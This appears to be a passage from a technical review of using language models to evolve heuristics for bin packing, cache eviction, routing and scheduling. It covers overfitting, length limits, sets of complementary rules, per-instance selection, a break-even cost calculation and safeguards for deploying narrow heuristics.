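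A developer can guard against this by weighting hard instances by how often they are likely to occur, or by rejecting any candidate whose average on ordinary instances falls. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) takes the second approach and aims to improve the worst results without giving up average performance. It was prompted by heuristics for admitting jobs to a GPU that greatly improved the average but did much worse on some workloads.

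A search can improve worst-case and average performance together. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) gives the language model instances on which its heuristic does badly and an explanation of why. It reports worst-case performance about 28 times better than FunSearch's, and better average performance.

Even a good generator can't expose weaknesses outside its range. RAISE's inner search changes the length of a list by at most 10%, so it would never reveal that a rule loses to Best-Fit on lists of 60 items. It also draws items in random order, so it can't test sorted arrivals. ASRO's generators can control the order, but they receive the number of items as a fixed input.

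A search can also overfit the generators that produce its training instances. Ke and colleagues found that results on structured instances became unstable when too few training instances came from the ordinary generator, which they attribute to heuristics fitting the evolved instances. Sampling error also remains, since ASRO scored each packing heuristic on only two lists per generator. Final tests therefore need instances from a source the search did not use.

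### Limits on program length

Shorter programs offer fewer ways to fit the scored instances, so a length limit should reduce overfitting, but the theory gives little help at realistic lengths. The counting formula that requires 170,000 instances for programs of up to 600 characters would allow only about 35 characters with 10,000 instances. The FunSearch Weibull rule is only a few lines long, yet it did worse on the benchmark suite than any other rule.

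The closest thing to an experiment comes from a different field. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that estimate whether a language model's factual claim is wrong. They scored programs on one dataset and tested them on eight others. The prompt allowed at most three features of the model's output. Programs written by the open model gpt-oss-120B stayed within this limit, while those written by Claude models used 10 to 30 features yet generalised better.

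This doesn't show that the limit did harm, because the programs came from different models. A fair test would run the same model with and without the limit. Seleznyov and colleagues also compared program length with accuracy on new claims from the scored dataset. Of six models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 consistently wrote more accurate programs when they wrote longer ones, so the right limit may depend on the model.

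In contrast, *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) found that when short programs were used to predict the behaviour of people and software agents, the shorter ones were more accurate, even though length was not part of the score. This is only a correlation, and behaviour that is easy to predict may simply need less code.

A milder option is to use length to choose between programs that score almost equally well. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) takes the simplest AlphaEvolve program whose score is within 0.005 of the best. Such a program is easier to read and check, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the paper presents the rule as a way to choose programs to interpret, not as evidence that simpler programs carry over better.

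A search can also include a prompt that asks the language model to simplify its own code. Ke and colleagues use one to remove redundant parts of a heuristic, and say that this often improves generalisation. They don't report a run without the prompt, so this benefit is still unconfirmed.

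## When a narrow heuristic is worth using

Some developers don't need a heuristic that works on a wide range of inputs, because their own inputs rarely change. Deliberately searching for a narrow heuristic makes sense if the workload is stable, the gain over existing rules is large enough to measure, and the search takes little enough time and compute to repeat when the workload changes.

Much of the evidence comes from caches, which keep copies of some data in fast storage and must evict some of it when they run out of room. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran 17 eviction algorithms on 106 traces, each from a different customer. No algorithm was best on even half of the traces, and the leading algorithms changed with cache size.

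### Results beyond the scored workload

The same group's earlier system, PolicySmith, searched for each eviction rule on a single trace. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, report eight such searches, each with 500 candidates. Every winning rule matched or beat all 14 existing algorithms on its own trace. They then ran each rule on the whole collection that its trace came from.

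| Collection | Traces | Share on which each rule beat all 14 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| CloudPhysics | 105 | 48%, 42%, 31%, 14% |
| Microsoft servers | 14 | 64%, 57%, 57%, 21% |

The paper concludes that the rules don't overfit to a single trace. This is reasonable for the better rules, since beating 14 algorithms at once is a demanding test. But the results varied a lot between searches, and GDSF, a rule from 1998, had a better average than any evolved rule on both collections. An operator with mixed workloads would do better with GDSF.

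The Vulcan experiments were stricter, because each search used only the first million requests of a trace and the test used the full trace. Over 32 combinations of trace, cache size and object size, the evolved rules beat all nine existing algorithms only twice, though they ranked in the top three 13 times. PolicySmith used different traces and algorithms, but its results may also look better partly because each rule's score on its own trace came from the same requests that guided the search. An operator can run all nine existing algorithms on recorded requests and keep the best, so a specialized rule is worth having only if it beats that algorithm.

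A rule for a different problem, managing computer memory, carried over much better. Some computers have both fast and slow memory, and the operating system decides which pages of data to keep in the fast part. Dwivedula and colleagues scored candidate rules on one benchmark program in an emulator. On real hardware, the winner beat a strong human-designed system by 14.2% on that program and matched it on three others. The rule ranks pages by their recent accesses and adds a bonus if accesses are rising. The bonus depends on a ratio, so doubling every access count leaves the ranking almost unchanged. FunSearch's packing rules lack this property because they depend on units.

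Specialising isn't always necessary. When running jobs on spot machines before a deadline, a single rule found by searching on 5% of the 21,600 cases did well on average across all of them. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest looking for one general rule when a problem has been little studied, and specialising when no single rule does well everywhere.

### Sets of complementary heuristics

An operator with several kinds of input can use a small set of specialists. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EoH-S*, evolve such sets. If *fᵢ(h)* is the gap between rule *h*'s result on instance *i* and a reference solution or bound, the score of a set *H* over *m* instances is

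*F(H) = (1/m) × Σᵢ min fᵢ(h)*, with the minimum taken over the rules *h* in *H*.

Only the best rule for each instance counts, so a member can be bad on most instances and still be valuable. Take these illustrative gaps:

| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 2% | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Rule B | 2% | 3% | 8% | 4.3% |
| Rule C | 10% | 9% | 2% | 7% |

Adding B to A leaves the score at 4%. Adding C, which has by far the worst average, lowers it to 2%.

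EoH-S keeps ten rules and updates them as follows:

1. A language model writes ten new rules. Some prompts show it the two current rules whose results differ most and ask for something new. Others ask it to revise one rule.
2. From the 20 rules, the system keeps the one with the best average.
3. It then repeatedly adds the rule that lowers *F* the most, until it has ten.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in the *EoH-S* preprint that finding the best possible set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Step 3 still has a guarantee because a new rule helps only on instances where it beats the best rule already in the set, so its benefit never increases as the set grows. For ten rules, the guarantee is at least 59% of the improvement that the best ten of the 20 could give over the best single rule, but only on the scored instances.

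The table compares EoH-S with EoH, which had the same training instances and number of evaluations. All figures are average gaps.

| Test instances | EoH, one rule | EoH, best of top ten | EoH-S, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, 1,000 items, capacity 200 | 2.40% | 2.16% | 1.13% |
| Packing, 10,000 items, capacity 200 | 1.70% | 1.52% | 0.14% |
| Travelling salesman, 50 cities | 14.2% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
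| Travelling salesman, 500 cities | 19.4% | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| Vehicle routing, 200 customers | 26.1% | 21.8% | 18.0% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, and EoH-S clearly wins it. Its lead over all the rival sets on travelling salesman instances is 27% to 49%, less than the 50% to 60% claimed in the text. ReEvo's top ten rules did slightly better than EoH-S on the vehicle-routing instances in the last row.

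Having ten rules doesn't help much if none of them suits the new input. The packing rules came from a search on Weibull lists only. On four of five older packing collections, the EoH-S set was at most 0.3 percentage points better than EoH's top ten. On the fifth, it cut the gap from 13.8% to 9.5%.

### Choosing a rule beforehand

The scores for sets are based on running all ten rules on each instance and keeping the best answer. This is possible for a travelling salesman problem, but it takes ten times the computation. The 2026 paper *Evolving Parallel Algorithm Portfolios via Potential-Aware Instance Generation with LLMs* uses this approach, evolving sets of algorithms to run side by side. Online packing doesn't allow trying every rule, because each placement is final. A selector has to choose a rule beforehand, and Liu and colleagues leave building one to future work.

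*On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection* (2026) measures the potential benefit of a selector as the difference between a perfect selector and the best single algorithm. In the example with rules A and C, a perfect selector has an average gap of 2%, and rule A alone has 4%. Choosing at random gives 5.5%, which is worse than always using rule A. If mistakes are equally likely on every list, the selector has to be right more than 71% of the time to beat rule A.

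The assumption about selection can also change how two systems compare. With one of the language models they used, Gungordu and colleagues' specialists for 50-city tours had an average gap of 6.01% for the best of three rules, 5.03% for the best of five and 3.15% for the best of the whole pool. The specialists' lead over a new run of EoH-S grew from 6% with three rules to 35% with the whole pool.

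Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, built selectors that choose a rule beforehand. They divided online packing into 4,500 classes by number of items, size distribution, arrival order, bin capacity and average item size. They evolved rules for 3,150 classes and tested on the other 1,350. For each test list, the selector could choose only among rules from the most similar classes.

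| Method | Average excess bins |
|---|---|
| Best-Fit | 10.85% |
| One EoH rule for everything | 10.84% |
| Random choice among rules from similar classes | 4.95% |
| Rule from the most similar class | 4.88% |
| Language model chooses | 4.78% |
| Small neural network chooses | 4.62% |

Nearly all the gain comes from having rules for similar classes, and choosing among them more cleverly adds at most 0.33 points. The main weakness is that the selector receives the class description before the first item arrives. A warehouse may know its bin capacity, but it would have to predict the number of items, their distribution and their order. *HeurAgenix* (2025) instead chooses again every five steps while it builds a solution.

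### Robusta: specialists for known weaknesses

Robusta, the system in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, starts from an existing heuristic and writes specialised heuristics for the inputs the original handles badly. The test case is a Microsoft heuristic for routing network traffic, which sends small demands along their shortest paths and then optimises the routes of the rest.

1. An analysis tool uses a mathematical model of the rule to find regions of the input space where it falls far short of the optimum.
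2. For each region, a language model compares bad cases with normal ones and suggests improvements.
3. A search similar to FunSearch writes a separate heuristic for each region, using those suggestions.

In one region, a few large demands share bottlenecks with many small ones. The original rule allocates the small demands first and leaves too little capacity for the large ones, so the specialized heuristic allocates the large ones first. It is slower and its mistakes are more serious, so it suits only this kind of traffic. Operators can inspect the demands and switch rules, or run several rules in parallel and keep the best result. Running them in parallel works here because the demands are known before routing starts.

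On 1,500 held-out cases, Robusta's worst gap was 0.5% of the original rule's, compared with 14% for FunSearch. But the tool found its bad cases by analysing the original rule, so those cases may miss new weaknesses in the specialists. The network also had only 20 nodes. On a 196-node network, a heuristic developed on the smaller one cut the worst gap only from 46% to 27%.

### A break-even calculation

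The point that Sim and colleagues make about the cost of narrow rules can be turned into a calculation. If the search, testing and installation cost *C*, the rule saves *s* per month and upkeep costs *u* per month, it breaks even after

*C / (s − u)* months.

A narrow heuristic is worth using if the workload is likely to stay the same long enough for the savings to exceed the cost of developing it. Those savings should be measured on held-out data against the best simple alternative, such as Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold packing rule.

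The Vulcan searches cost $5 to $15 each in language-model fees, compared with an old estimate of $800 to $1,400 for a FunSearch run. The search for a spot-machine rule cost $11. The rule it found saved $2.81 more per job than a rule from an unrestricted search, so about four jobs would cover the fee.

The next example uses $1,400 and $11 as search costs, but its other inputs are illustrative. A company spends $50,000 a month on machines. A narrow heuristic saves 1% of that, or $500, and monitoring it costs $100. Testing and installing it costs $3,000 in staff time.

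| | Search at $1,400 | Search at $11 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost up front | $4,400 | $3,011 |
| Months to break even | 11 | 7.5 |
| Net result if the workload changes after 6 months | −$2,000 | −$611 |
| Net result if it changes after 24 months | $5,200 | $6,589 |

The search became more than 100 times cheaper, but the break-even time fell by only about a third, because staff time makes up most of the cost. Repeat searches can be much cheaper if the company reuses its tests. With $500 of staff time, a second search at $11 would break even in 1.3 months. At Google's size, the gain from the Borg rule would presumably pay for any of these searches almost at once.

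The calculation assumes that the company stops using the rule as soon as the workload changes. On the broad packing suite, the FunSearch Weibull rule used about twice as many bins as Best-Fit. If a workload change doubled this company's costs for a week before anyone noticed, the company would lose about $11,500, or 29 months of net savings.

### Using a specialist safely

A scope check tests whether the input is the kind the rule was developed for. For the FunSearch uniform rule, it could require bins of capacity 150, item sizes from 20 to 100 and an expected list length of at least 120. A list containing only items of size 70 would pass, although the rule uses twice as many bins as Best-Fit on it. Comparing the distribution of recent sizes with the expected one would detect this, but only after some items had arrived.

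When the check fails, the system needs a fallback, usually the classical rule. Best-Fit can take over in the middle of a list because it works with whatever bins are open. It can't repack the items already placed, though, so bins that the narrow heuristic left half-empty for later items may stay that way. The classical rule may also do badly on the new input.

Some safeguards work before the rule runs. Dwivedula and colleagues make the language model write its rules in a restricted language without pointers or unbounded loops. This prevents memory errors and endless running as long as the surrounding library is sound, but it doesn't prevent bad decisions. When they let a coding agent write cache code freely, one program contained a memory error that their tests never triggered.

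An operator monitoring a narrow heuristic has to compare it with the classical rule, since a rise in wasted space could just mean that the items have become harder to pack. For packing, the operator can easily do this by replaying each day's items through Best-Fit, because the way items are packed doesn't usually affect which ones arrive next. Replay is less reliable for schedulers because users may react to faster service. A daily average can also hide a rare kind of list on which the narrow heuristic does very badly.

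The last safeguard is a trigger for a new search, such as the rule's lead over Best-Fit staying below half its original size for two weeks. In the PolicySmith paper, Dwivedula and colleagues distinguish obvious changes, such as new hardware, from gradual ones that nobody announces. They propose keeping old rules in a library so a system can switch back when an earlier workload returns. They assume a trigger exists and don't test one. A sensitive trigger reacts to noise, while a slow one misses changes that come and go within a day. A trigger based on a shrinking lead also won't fire if the lead holds steady but a much better rule has become possible.

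A new search also needs new data. Just after a change, the operator has few recordings of the new workload and must divide them into scored, validation and held-out instances. Until there are enough recordings, the classical rule may be safer.
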